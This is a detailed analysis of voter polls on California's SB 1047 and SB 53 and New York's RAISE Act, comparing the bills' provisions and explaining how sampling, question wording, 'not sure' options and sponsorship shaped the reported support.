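# Voter polls on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in 2025

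## The three bills and how to read a poll about them

In 2025 California and New York each enacted a law aimed at the companies that train the most powerful AI models. Both laws require the biggest of these companies to publish a safety plan explaining how they test for and limit severe risks, and to tell the state when something goes seriously wrong. Severe risks include a model giving expert help with building a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks unsupervised. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 19 December 2025.

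Pollsters asked voters in both states about these bills or their main requirements, often on behalf of organisations with a stake in the answer. Since SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did, the polls might show whether a narrower law wins more support, or at least loses less of it among Republicans and people who sympathise with the technology industry. That comparison only works if respondents were judging different things for the two bills and the polls can detect a difference of the expected size, and it is not obvious that either condition holds.

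### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered some modified versions of those models if the modification alone cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down completely, and write and publish a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes such as a cyberattack on infrastructure, or comparably grave harm. It had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

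Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the thresholds that determined which models the bill covered. ("Frontier" models are those at the leading edge.) The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were.

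Liability most clearly separates SB 1047 from the bills that followed. The Attorney General could sue for damages, including punitive damages. For violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also faced a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model just over the $100 million threshold, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million.

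The legislature passed this text in the last days of August 2024. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* lists amendments on 19 and 22 August, so anyone polled in July or early August was asked about an earlier draft.

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for singling out large, expensive models whatever their use and ignoring smaller specialised ones, which he said risked giving the public a false sense of security. These objections are a little odd in hindsight, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test. He did not object to safety plans as such, and wrote in the same message that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

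### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers to recommend a policy. Their final report, published in June 2025, called for "targeted interventions", and Wiener then revised SB 53 to match it more closely (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

The bill continued to narrow after that. In July 2025 an Assembly committee proposed amendments that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030 and limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. By September the audit requirement was gone, the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, and the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls the result "much narrower than its predecessor" and attributes the cuts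 to "opposition concerns". A California poll question that mentions compulsory outside audits therefore describes SB 1047 or the summer draft of SB 53, not the enacted law.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has two tiers of requirements. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue ("large developers") must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.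 The law protects employees who work on such risks and report them, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

Some of SB 53's provisions are weaker than a one-line summary suggests. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The law does require more than paperwork, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published plan. But "transparency bill" is a fair name for it, since it sets no minimum standard for the plan and has no rule against releasing a dangerous model. A developer with a weak plan would comply if it described the plan honestly and followed it.

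### The RAISE Act, twice

That name fits the bill New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 much less well. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train such models. They had to write and publish a safety plan, disclose safety incidents within 72 hours, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place before deploying a model. The bill also prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage. That prohibition is very close to the one in SB 1047. Penalties ran up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same figures SB 1047 would have produced at its $100 million threshold.

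The RAISE Act's ban on unsafe deployment is easy to overlook because it appears in a section headed "Transparency requirements". The sponsors' publicity didn't make it more visible. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) lists the bill's main provisions as published plans and risk evaluations, disclosure of serious incidents, and penalties for companies that fall short, but omits the ban. Gounardes, the bill's Senate sponsor, had no reason to lead with its most contentious clause, but a pollster who worked from a summary like this would have asked New Yorkers about a milder bill.

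Beacon Research polled New Yorkers in May, before the final text of the RAISE Act existed. The New York State Senate's print of 3 June still contained annual independent audits and whistleblower protection. The print of 9 June dropped both but kept the ban on deployment. So the New York bill under discussion that spring went well beyond disclosure and was, if anything, closer to SB 1047 than the version that passed was.

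Hochul did not want the June text. She reportedly threatened to replace all of it with California's law or else veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the end she signed the bill as passed, on the understanding that lawmakers would then rewrite it, and attached a memorandum criticising its "broad compliance obligations". She signed the rewrite on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes. (New York does this often enough to have a name for it, a chapter amendment.)

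The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that carried the agreed changes, repealed the June text and replaced it with one that follows SB 53 almost clause by clause. It dropped the ban on deployment but kept New York's 72-hour deadline. It also set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and created a developer-funded office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The last column of the table gives these agreed terms because people usually mean them when they refer to the RAISE Act "as signed".

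| | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, agreed at signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Over 10^26 operations; main duties only above $500 million revenue | Over 10^26 operations; over $100 million total training compute | As SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
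| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
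| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | In force 1 January 2026 | Replaced March 2026 | In force 1 January 2027 |

### Who answers, and how far chance can move the result

Some polls sample all registered voters. Others sample only likely voters, those the pollster expects to turn out based on their past voting or stated intentions. Firms define likely voters differently, and likely voters tend to be older than registered voters as a whole. This difference in samples may fully explain a gap of a few points in support between the two kinds of poll.

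Most of the polls on these bills drew respondents from opt-in online panels, pools of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the electorate on traits such as age, sex and education, but weighting cannot correct for whatever else is unusual about people who join survey panels. In *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Mercer and Lau of the Pew Research Center checked survey answers against known national figures. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 percentage points on average, compared with 2.6 for panels recruited at random. The errors were largest for young adults and Hispanic adults, which is a particular problem for polls of California because of its large Hispanic population.

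The published margin of error covers none of that. It measures only the luck of the draw, and it assumes a random sample. For a result *p* (as a fraction) from *n* respondents, the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 1,000 respondents and a result near 50 percent, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or about 3.1 points either way. If the pollster drew many such samples, about 19 in 20 results would fall within 3.1 points of the true figure. The margin is slightly smaller for results further from 50 percent (2.8 points at 70 percent), and weighting usually widens it.

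The difference between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll alone, because both have sampling error. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared margins, so for two polls of 1,000 people, each with a margin of 3.1 points, it is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points. A difference between 60 percent support for one bill and 63 percent for another is well within what chance alone could produce, but a difference between 60 and 70 percent is not.

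The party gap is support among Democrats minus support among Republicans. In a poll of 1,000 people that includes 450 Democrats and 300 Republicans, the margin of error is about 4.6 points for Democrats, 5.7 for Republicans, and 7.3 for the gap between them. The gap would have to shift by more than 10 points between two such polls to show a real change. A crosstab, the breakdown of a result by group, can therefore easily seem to show Republicans warming to a narrower bill when their support hasn't changed.

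### What the question does to the answer

Few voters have read a bill on frontier AI models, and many will first hear of it from the interviewer. They respond to the poll's description of the bill, so the wording matters more than it would on a topic like abortion, where people already have a view.

These effects can be large. In January 2003, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, and 68 percent did. Support fell 25 points, to 43 percent, when the question added that American forces might suffer thousands of casualties. A question about an AI bill is similarly one-sided if it describes bioweapons but omits compliance costs, or if it dwells on lost jobs but omits bioweapons.

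People also tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them, which is called acquiescence or agreement bias. In an example from Pew's guidance on writing questions, 55 percent agreed that the best way to ensure peace is through military strength, but only 33 percent chose that statement when the alternative was one in favour of diplomacy. "Do you support a law requiring AI companies to have a safety plan?" is very easy to agree with, so high support for it is unsurprising.

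The standard remedy is balanced wording, in which the pollster gives both sides' main arguments before asking for a view, so that respondents hear a reason to say no. This helps a good deal, but someone still has to choose the arguments, and a weak version of the opposing case can help the sponsor more than leaving it out would. The most convincing polls are those whose wording both sides helped write.

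A poll that offers "not sure" as an answer will report lower support and lower opposition than one that presses for an opinion. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser asked about an obscure but real piece of legislation, the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978. About three in ten respondents gave an opinion when the question did not mention having no opinion, and about one in ten did when it explicitly allowed for that. Frontier AI bills are less obscure, but probably not by much for most voters. A result of 60 percent in favour, 20 percent opposed and 20 percent unsure is the same balance of opinion as 75 to 25 with nobody unsure, provided the undecided would split like everyone else (which is a guess). Comparing only the two support figures would make this look like a 15-point rise.

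Whoever pays for the poll makes all of these choices. A commissioned poll, one funded by an organisation with a stake in the result, need not be dishonest, and the respondents and their answers are normally real. But the sponsor approves the wording and can decline to publish a disappointing result, so the published polls are a selected set. This affects the topline, the overall percentage for or against, the most. Differences within a single poll are more reliable, for instance between two versions of a question put to randomly chosen halves of the sample, because both numbers come from the same sponsor, panel and week. Comparisons between answers to an identical question asked a year apart are the next most reliable. The easiest comparison to make, between one sponsor's 2024 topline on SB 1047 and another sponsor's 2025 topline on different requirements, is the least reliable.

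## Polls commissioned by supporters of SB 1047 in 2024

Supporters of SB 1047 commissioned two polls of Californians that were conducted within seven weeks of each other in 2024. One found 77 percent support for the bill and the other found 59 percent. A 2025 poll that found 68 percent support for SB 53's requirements would be a decrease from the first result but an increase from the second, so the reason for the 18-point difference matters when comparing 2024 and 2025.

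### The David Binder Research survey

David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) summarises interviews with 800 likely voters between 18 and 22 May 2024. The state Senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May, during the fieldwork. The firm took names from the voter file, the official list of registered voters with their voting history, and reached people by phone, email and text, in English and Spanish. This is a sounder way to find voters than an opt-in panel, though people who respond to pollsters also differ from other voters. The stated margin of error is 3.5 points.

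The summary does not name the client, but Lee and Hussain (2024), in *California Lawmakers Consider Action to Regulate AI*, identified it as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco nonprofit. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, lists the fund as one of SB 1047's three sponsors. In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose it or campaign for it. According to The American Prospect, the nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, helped write SB 1047.

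Respondents heard a three-sentence proposal that would require California companies developing "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" to test them for safety risks before release. If the tests showed that someone could use a system to cause a catastrophe (the examples were biological weapons, a power grid shutdown and financial disruption), the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards". The state's Attorney General could hold a company accountable if it failed to test or add the safeguards.

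The poll's description of the bill's core is fair, but it left out the shutdown requirement and the new state oversight body, and it gave respondents no reason to oppose the bill.

Of all respondents, 77 percent supported the proposal, including 55 percent who supported it strongly. Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 73 percent among both independents and Republicans, a party gap of only 9 points. After respondents heard more about the bill's core provisions, support rose to 82 percent, with a gain of a few points in each party. The firm mentions no opposing arguments at either stage, so the rise is poor evidence of how support would hold up in a real campaign.

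The firm did not publish the share of respondents who opposed the proposal. The remaining 23 percent could be mostly opponents or mostly people with no opinion, so this poll cannot serve as a baseline for measuring whether opposition softened in 2025.

Supporters still presented the 77 percent result as a fact about SB 1047. On the day of the veto, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) listed "77% of California voters" in the coalition behind the bill, alongside unions and Turing Award winners. Those voters had endorsed a short summary of the bill in May, before the August amendments.

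### The AI Policy Institute poll

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, largely through polls. In *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*, AIPI describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public has valid concerns about AI and wants regulation. It surveyed 1,000 Californians through online panels on 9 July 2024, in English only. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that backed SB 1047, released the results two weeks later in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). Neither announcement names a separate funder.

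AIPI named SB 1047 in its question and described the bill as requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. It then gave two sentences of supporters' arguments, which covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and the need for precautions as models grow more powerful. Three sentences of opponents' arguments followed, saying that the bill would harm innovation, that its supporters were fearmongering, that red tape would drive companies out of California, and that small and open-source developers would suffer most. Respondents could support the bill, oppose it or answer "not sure".

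The topline document, Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), confirms the headline figures of 59 percent in support and 20 percent opposed, with 22 percent not sure (the total is 101 because of rounding). It also confirms the party results in the table below. A plurality of Republicans supported the bill, by 44 percent to 33.

AIPI's press release reported the party results less carefully. It described support as "even higher" among Democrats, at 71 percent, and independents, at 51 percent, although 51 percent is lower than the overall figure of 59 percent. It also omitted that less than half of Republicans supported SB 1047, giving only a 66 percent Republican figure for one general safety requirement.

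The poll is also less precise than a random sample of its size would be, probably because of heavy weighting. AIPI reported a margin of error of 5.2 points, which is what a random sample of about 355 people would give.

| | David Binder Research | AI Policy Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 18–22 May 2024 | 9 July 2024 |
| Sample | 800 likely voters, from the voter file | 1,000 Californians, from online panels |
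| Language | English and Spanish | English |
| Stated margin of error | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Main requirements described | Tests before release, reasonable safeguards | Safety tests, appropriate precautions |
| Consequence for the company | Accountable to the Attorney General | Liable for catastrophic harm |
| Opponents' arguments | None | Innovation, red tape, companies leaving, small and open-source developers |
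| Support | 77% | 59% |
| Oppose | Not published | 20% |
| Not sure | Not published | 22% |
| Democrats | 82% support | 71% support, 10% oppose |
| Independents | 73% support | 51% support, 24% oppose |
| Republicans | 73% support | 44% support, 33% oppose |

### Where the 18 points could come from

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the two polls. That difference is roughly three times its margin of error, which is √(3.5² + 5.2²), or about 6.3 points.

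The "not sure" option could explain 16 of the 18 points between the AIPI and Binder results, or only 8, depending on how many people in the Binder poll had no view on the proposal. If AIPI's undecided respondents had had to choose, and had split like the others, support would have been 59 / (59 + 20), or 75 percent, 2 points below the Binder figure. This comparison assumes that everyone in the Binder poll had an opinion, but 10 percent of them were unsure on another question, whether they trusted AI companies to focus on safety. If 10 percent had no view on the proposal either, the equivalent AIPI figure would be 90 percent of 75, or about 67 percent, and something other than the "not sure" option would have to explain the remaining 10 points.

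AIPI asked the same respondents whether they supported the bill and then how their state legislators should vote on it. The share who were not sure rose from 22 percent on the first question to 38 percent on the second, which lowered support from 59 to 47 percent and opposition from 20 to 15 percent. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about three to one on both questions.

A national poll helps to separate support for the proposal from the effect of the arguments. Economic Security Project Action, which calls itself a co-sponsor of the bill, paid YouGov to survey 1,136 registered U.S. voters in September 2024. The question repeated the Binder proposal almost word for word, after an introduction explaining that California's legislature had passed the bill. Unlike the Binder summary, Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) reports the full results, with 78 percent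 in support, 12 percent opposed and 10 percent not sure.

(The better-known figure from that poll is 80 percent, which is in the title of Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). It comes from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign the bill or reject it, with no third answer. A campaign page, *Help spread the word!*, then presented it as the share of Americans who supported the bill.)

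A national sample can't provide a baseline for California. But this survey, like AIPI's, used an online panel and offered a "not sure" option, and its result was almost the same as Binder's. Among people who gave an opinion, 87 percent were in favour, compared with 75 percent in the AIPI poll. The answer options or the use of an online panel are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between AIPI's July result and Binder's.

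The more likely explanation is what respondents heard before they answered. AIPI's own poll supports this. When AIPI asked about the bill's elements one at a time, without repeating the arguments, 67 percent supported testing for catastrophic harm and 70 percent supported liability. The main question had described both provisions, but each got more support alone than the bill did when presented with its critics' arguments. The undecided share stayed about the same, so the extra support matched lower opposition. The comparison is imperfect because people may judge a single provision differently from a whole bill, and these respondents had already heard the arguments. But wording can have effects this large. The California Chamber of Commerce found 28 percent support that August when it described the bill in hostile terms.

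Nobody can divide the 18 points exactly between the arguments and the "not sure" option, because the two interact. Someone who would have agreed with the Binder proposal may become unsure after hearing that the bill could drive companies out of California. That person would choose "not sure" if it were offered, but might well have still expressed support if it were not. A pollster could measure each effect by randomly assigning respondents to four versions of the question, with and without arguments and with and without "not sure". Neither organisation published such a test.

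The samples also differed, and interview language may explain some of the gap in support, but it cannot explain most of it. AIPI polled only in English and found 60 percent support among Latino respondents. The Latino Community Foundation (2024), which also backed the bill, offered interviews in English or Spanish, and Economic Security Project Action cites its result as 75 percent support among California's Latino voters. AIPI may therefore have missed some support by not interviewing in Spanish. But the polls also differed among white voters, few of whom would have needed an interview in Spanish. AIPI found 61 percent support among them, and Binder found 82 percent after giving the extra information.

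Timing may also have affected AIPI's result. The campaign against the bill was well under way by mid-July, and Fortune (2024) reported that Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, another of the bill's sponsors, had not expected it to be so large. Some of the campaign's message may have reached voters by the time AIPI polled them. If so, the effect did not last. The American Prospect reported that AIPI's later polls found 65 percent support in early August and 70 percent by late August.

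The 11-point rise in under two months is more than chance would easily produce. Even if both polls had a 5.2-point margin of error, the margin on the difference would be about 7.4 points. This makes AIPI's July poll a problematic baseline. Its result is the lowest of the three, so a 2025 poll on SB 53 will compare more favorably with it than with the August polls.

### Republicans and the party gap

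Support was lower in the AIPI poll than in the Binder poll by 11 points among Democrats, 22 among independents, and 29 among Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was therefore 9 points in the Binder poll and 27 in the AIPI poll.

This comparison is less reliable than the one between the overall results. If each sample was 45 percent Democratic and 30 percent Republican, and AIPI's 1,000 respondents had an effective sample size of 355, the margin of error on the party gap is about 7 points for Binder and 12 for AIPI. The margin on the change between the two polls is about 14 points. The observed change of 18 points exceeds that, but not by much.

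The "not sure" option explains very little of it, since Democrats, independents and Republicans chose that option at similar rates (19, 25 and 23 percent). The arguments, which Binder's respondents did not hear, are a better explanation. Red tape and departing businesses are standard Republican objections to regulation, so hearing them gives Republicans a familiar reason to oppose a bill.

The party gap on SB 1047 may be smaller than 27 points even when a question includes both sides' arguments. In September, the AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reported 68 percent support among Democrats and 53 percent among Republicans, a gap of 15 points, on a question the institute had written with a critic of the bill. A small party gap on SB 53 in a question without opposing arguments would not be evidence that the bill's narrower design had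 won Republicans over, because SB 1047 also had a small gap when Binder asked about it that way.

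## The opponents' poll and the jointly written poll on SB 1047

When the California Assembly voted on SB 1047 on 28 August 2024, two polls of the same electorate showed very different levels of support for the bill. AIPI had just published one that found 70 percent in support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, was circulating another that found 28 percent in support and 46 percent opposed. Gardiner and Korte (2024) reported in Politico, in *Newsom's scaled-back surrogate role*, that both camps were using their numbers to try to influence the vote. Two weeks later, AIPI and one of the bill's critics jointly wrote a poll that found 62 percent in support and 25 percent opposed.

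### The Chamber of Commerce poll

The polling firm Bold Decision interviewed 1,005 likely voters online from 9 to 12 August 2024, with a stated margin of error of 3.1 points. Rosenblatt (2024) presented the results in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* without naming a client, but the Chamber presumably paid for the poll, since it circulated the results and defended the wording. Rosenblatt printed the full wording of five questions and their answers, but gave no results by party.

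The question about SB 1047 came fourth. Respondents first said how much they had heard about AI (87 percent had heard "a lot" or "some") and whether they viewed it positively (33 percent) or negatively (26 percent). After then reading that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, 80 percent said it was very or somewhat important for California to lead the AI industry. California had about 18 million payroll jobs at the time, so 11 million more would have been an increase of about 60 percent.

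Respondents then read that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could face tens of millions of dollars in fines if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". They also read that "some say" such rules could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. They could choose strong or mild support, strong or mild opposition, or "neutral". Twenty-one percent strongly opposed the bill, 11 percent strongly supported it, and 26 percent were neutral.

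Parts of this description were accurate. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 3 July, was the version current during the fieldwork, and it did create a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, under a new board. The size of the fines was also about right, since the maximums for a model that just met the bill's cost threshold were about $10 million and $30 million. The bill did not yet contain the limit that The American Prospect cited in its objection, which allowed the Attorney General to sue only if a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the limit on penalties for harmless violations among the changes that Wiener made a few days after Bold Decision's interviews.

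The description first goes wrong on the agency's powers. Under the July text, the division could review companies' compliance reports, charge fees and, from 2027, adjust which models the bill covered. It could also issue guidance, but developers wrote their own safety plans and only had to "consider" that guidance. The fines were for breaking the bill's requirements, not for disobeying "orders from state bureaucrats", and the state had to win them in court. By the time the Chamber circulated the poll, amendments had removed the division.

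"Small startup companies" is the least defensible phrase. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls the idea that the bill applied directly to startups and small businesses potentially the most widespread misrepresentation. The bill covered developers training a model from scratch only if they spent more than $100 million on it. The July text also covered anyone who modified such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 computing operations, with no minimum cost. A well-funded startup might conceivably have done that, though a small one almost certainly could not have. The August amendments added a $10 million minimum for such modifications.

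People disagreed about whether SB 1047 would drive companies out of California. A week before the vote, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or move. Researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea that companies would leave when The American Prospect asked them about it. The bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company that moved its offices but kept its Californian customers would still have had to comply. A pollster could fairly present the prediction as one side's argument, but Rosenblatt's question included nothing from the other side. It did not mention safety tests, cyberattacks or biological weapons, so respondents were not told what the bill was for.

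### The criticism and the Chamber's reply

The Chamber did not publish the full results at first. After The American Prospect obtained them, Wiener called the SB 1047 item "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described a bill that nobody had written. A Democratic strategist unconnected to the bill called it "really badly biased" and was surprised that opposition had reached only 46 percent. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, also pointed out that such a leading question had not produced a majority against the bill.

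Bold Decision ran a real survey with a loaded question, so "push poll" is not quite the right term. Strictly, a push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey, where the caller wants to spread a claim and has little interest in the answers. The answers to Bold Decision's question measure the reaction of likely voters to the opponents' case when nobody rebuts it.

Denise Davis replied for the Chamber that the wording came directly from the bill, and highlighted its text on financial penalties. Her reply is a fair defence of "tens of millions of dollars", but it does not justify "small startup companies" or "state bureaucrats". Rosenblatt did not comment before the article appeared.

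In his summary of the results, Rosenblatt wrote that likely voters "express great concern" that laws like SB 1047 would hamper innovation and hurt jobs, but none of the five published questions asked whether they had that concern. The worry about jobs was in the wording of the question. He also reported that voters preferred federal to state AI safety policymaking by 51 percent to 25, but they gave that answer immediately after reading about Sacramento's bureaucrats.

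### A poll that a critic helped write

Supporters' polls had drawn criticism too. The AI Policy Institute cites criticism of earlier research as background to the joint poll, but does not say who made it or what they objected to. One weakness of the institute's own July question is that it left out audits, paperwork and a new state board, which were much of what the bill's critics disliked.

AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the new poll's questions with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* describes Ball as a prominent critic of SB 1047 who later served as a White House AI adviser. AIPI surveyed 1,018 likely voters on 13 and 14 September 2024, after the legislature passed the bill and before Newsom vetoed it. The stated margin of error is 3.5 points.

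The main question gave the bill's full name and said it would require developers of large AI models to implement safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance. The question added that the bill would create a state board to regulate the models and let the Attorney General sue over violations. Respondents then read the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify), which opponents consider essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Last, they read the supporters' argument about cyberattacks, biological weapons and the need for precautions.

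If anything, this description makes the bill sound a little tougher than it was by September. According to Brookings, the board's job was to update the thresholds and issue guidance, and the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. But the question left out two of the bill's most demanding provisions, the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

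Sixty-two percent of respondents supported the bill, 25 percent opposed it and 13 percent took neither side. Support was 68 percent among Democrats, 58 percent among independents and 53 percent among Republicans. If the sample was 45 percent Democratic and 30 percent Republican, the 15-point gap between the two parties has a margin of error of about 8 points. Republican support exceeds 50 percent by less than the margin of error for that group, so it could be a plurality rather than a majority.

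AIPI then asked the same people a series of questions in which they had to choose between the two sides.

| Choice put to respondents | Supporters' side | Opponents' side | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support or oppose the bill | 62% | 25% | 68% support | 53% support |
| Which side's arguments they agree with more | 54% | 28% | 61% to 24% | 46% to 35% |
| Which side they agree with, after reading who is on each | 48% | 33% | 50% to 32% | 47% to 38% |
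| Bigger worry: malicious use of AI, or power concentrated in big technology companies | 54% | 31% | | |
| California should lead if Congress does not act, or only Washington should regulate | 47% | 34% | | |

The question about arguments presented the opponents' case more fully. Respondents read that the bill could concentrate power in the industry, that AI laws should deal with current harms, and that the national government should handle long-term risks. Net support for the bill fell from 37 points to 26.

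The lead fell again, to 15 points, when respondents read who was on each side. The supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Los Angeles Times and a large union. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, San Francisco's mayor London Breed, and many startups and investors. Almost all of the drop came from Democrats, and the party gap shrank to 3 points. This was probably because the best-known politician on the list was a Democrat who opposed the bill, while Musk had endorsed Donald Trump that July. A small party gap on this question is therefore weak evidence that the parties agree about regulating AI.

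In the Chamber's poll, voters preferred federal to state policy by two to one when Rosenblatt asked which was best. When the question about who should regulate offered a choice between California and waiting for a Congress that had not acted, California led by 13 points. Both preferences could be sincere, since many people would rather have a federal law but would accept a state law if there isn't one.

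### Why it is the best baseline, and what it leaves unsettled

Ball had reason to object if the joint poll described the bill too favorably or presented his arguments weakly, and Colson had reason to object to the reverse. Neither the Binder poll, which found 77 percent support, nor the Chamber's poll had this check. The joint poll also reports both support and opposition, which are needed for a comparison with 2025, and it describes a bill close to the one Newsom vetoed.

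A university poll from the same weeks provides some evidence that the 62 percent figure is not a product of AIPI's methods. Political scientists from three Californian universities, who had no stake in the bill, surveyed 1,685 likely voters from 12 to 25 September. USC's *State poll* (2024) reports that 56.9 percent supported SB 1047 and 14.7 percent opposed it. Both figures are lower than in the joint poll because far more people took neither side. Among those who did take a side, 79 percent supported the bill, compared with 71 percent in the joint poll. USC's announcement summarises the bill only as requiring safety measures from developers of advanced models, so the poll helps check the general level of support but not the effect of the arguments.

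Joint drafting is weaker evidence of a balanced poll than it might seem, because Ball is only one critic, and an unusually conciliatory one. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story* quotes him suggesting, after the veto, that the bill be broken into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements. The main question used an argument about open-source AI and concentrated power, which matters a great deal to people who follow AI policy but probably means little to most voters. It left out the Chamber's main argument, that the bill would reduce jobs and investment in California. AIPI's July question had included a version of that argument, and Republican support was 9 points lower then. Respondents also heard the opponents' arguments last in July but the supporters' last in September, which may have helped the bill slightly.

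The AI Policy Institute says only that it reached people through "online web panels". It does not name the firm that ran the survey, or say who paid for it or how the panels recruited their members. The interviews were in English only, and the published list of weighting factors includes education, gender, race and the 2020 vote but not age. Ball's involvement in the wording does not guarantee that the fieldwork was sound. A sample of people who were unusually worried about AI would have inflated the result however fair the questions were.

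### Did voters have a view of SB 1047?

Support for SB 1047 among Californians ranged from 28 to 77 percent within four months, which shows that few voters knew much about the bill, though not necessarily that they had no settled view of it. AIPI's *Poll* found 65 percent support on 4 and 5 August. Bold Decision began interviewing four days later and found 28 percent. No event in those few days could plausibly have changed the minds of more than a third of the electorate, and chance accounts for perhaps 6 of the 37 points. People who already knew what was in the bill would have had little reason to change their answer because a pollster described it differently.

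The two polls in effect asked about different bills, so the range does not show that voters had no opinion about regulating AI. Someone who wants safety tests for the most powerful models but objects to officials fining small startups could consistently support AIPI's version and oppose the Chamber's.

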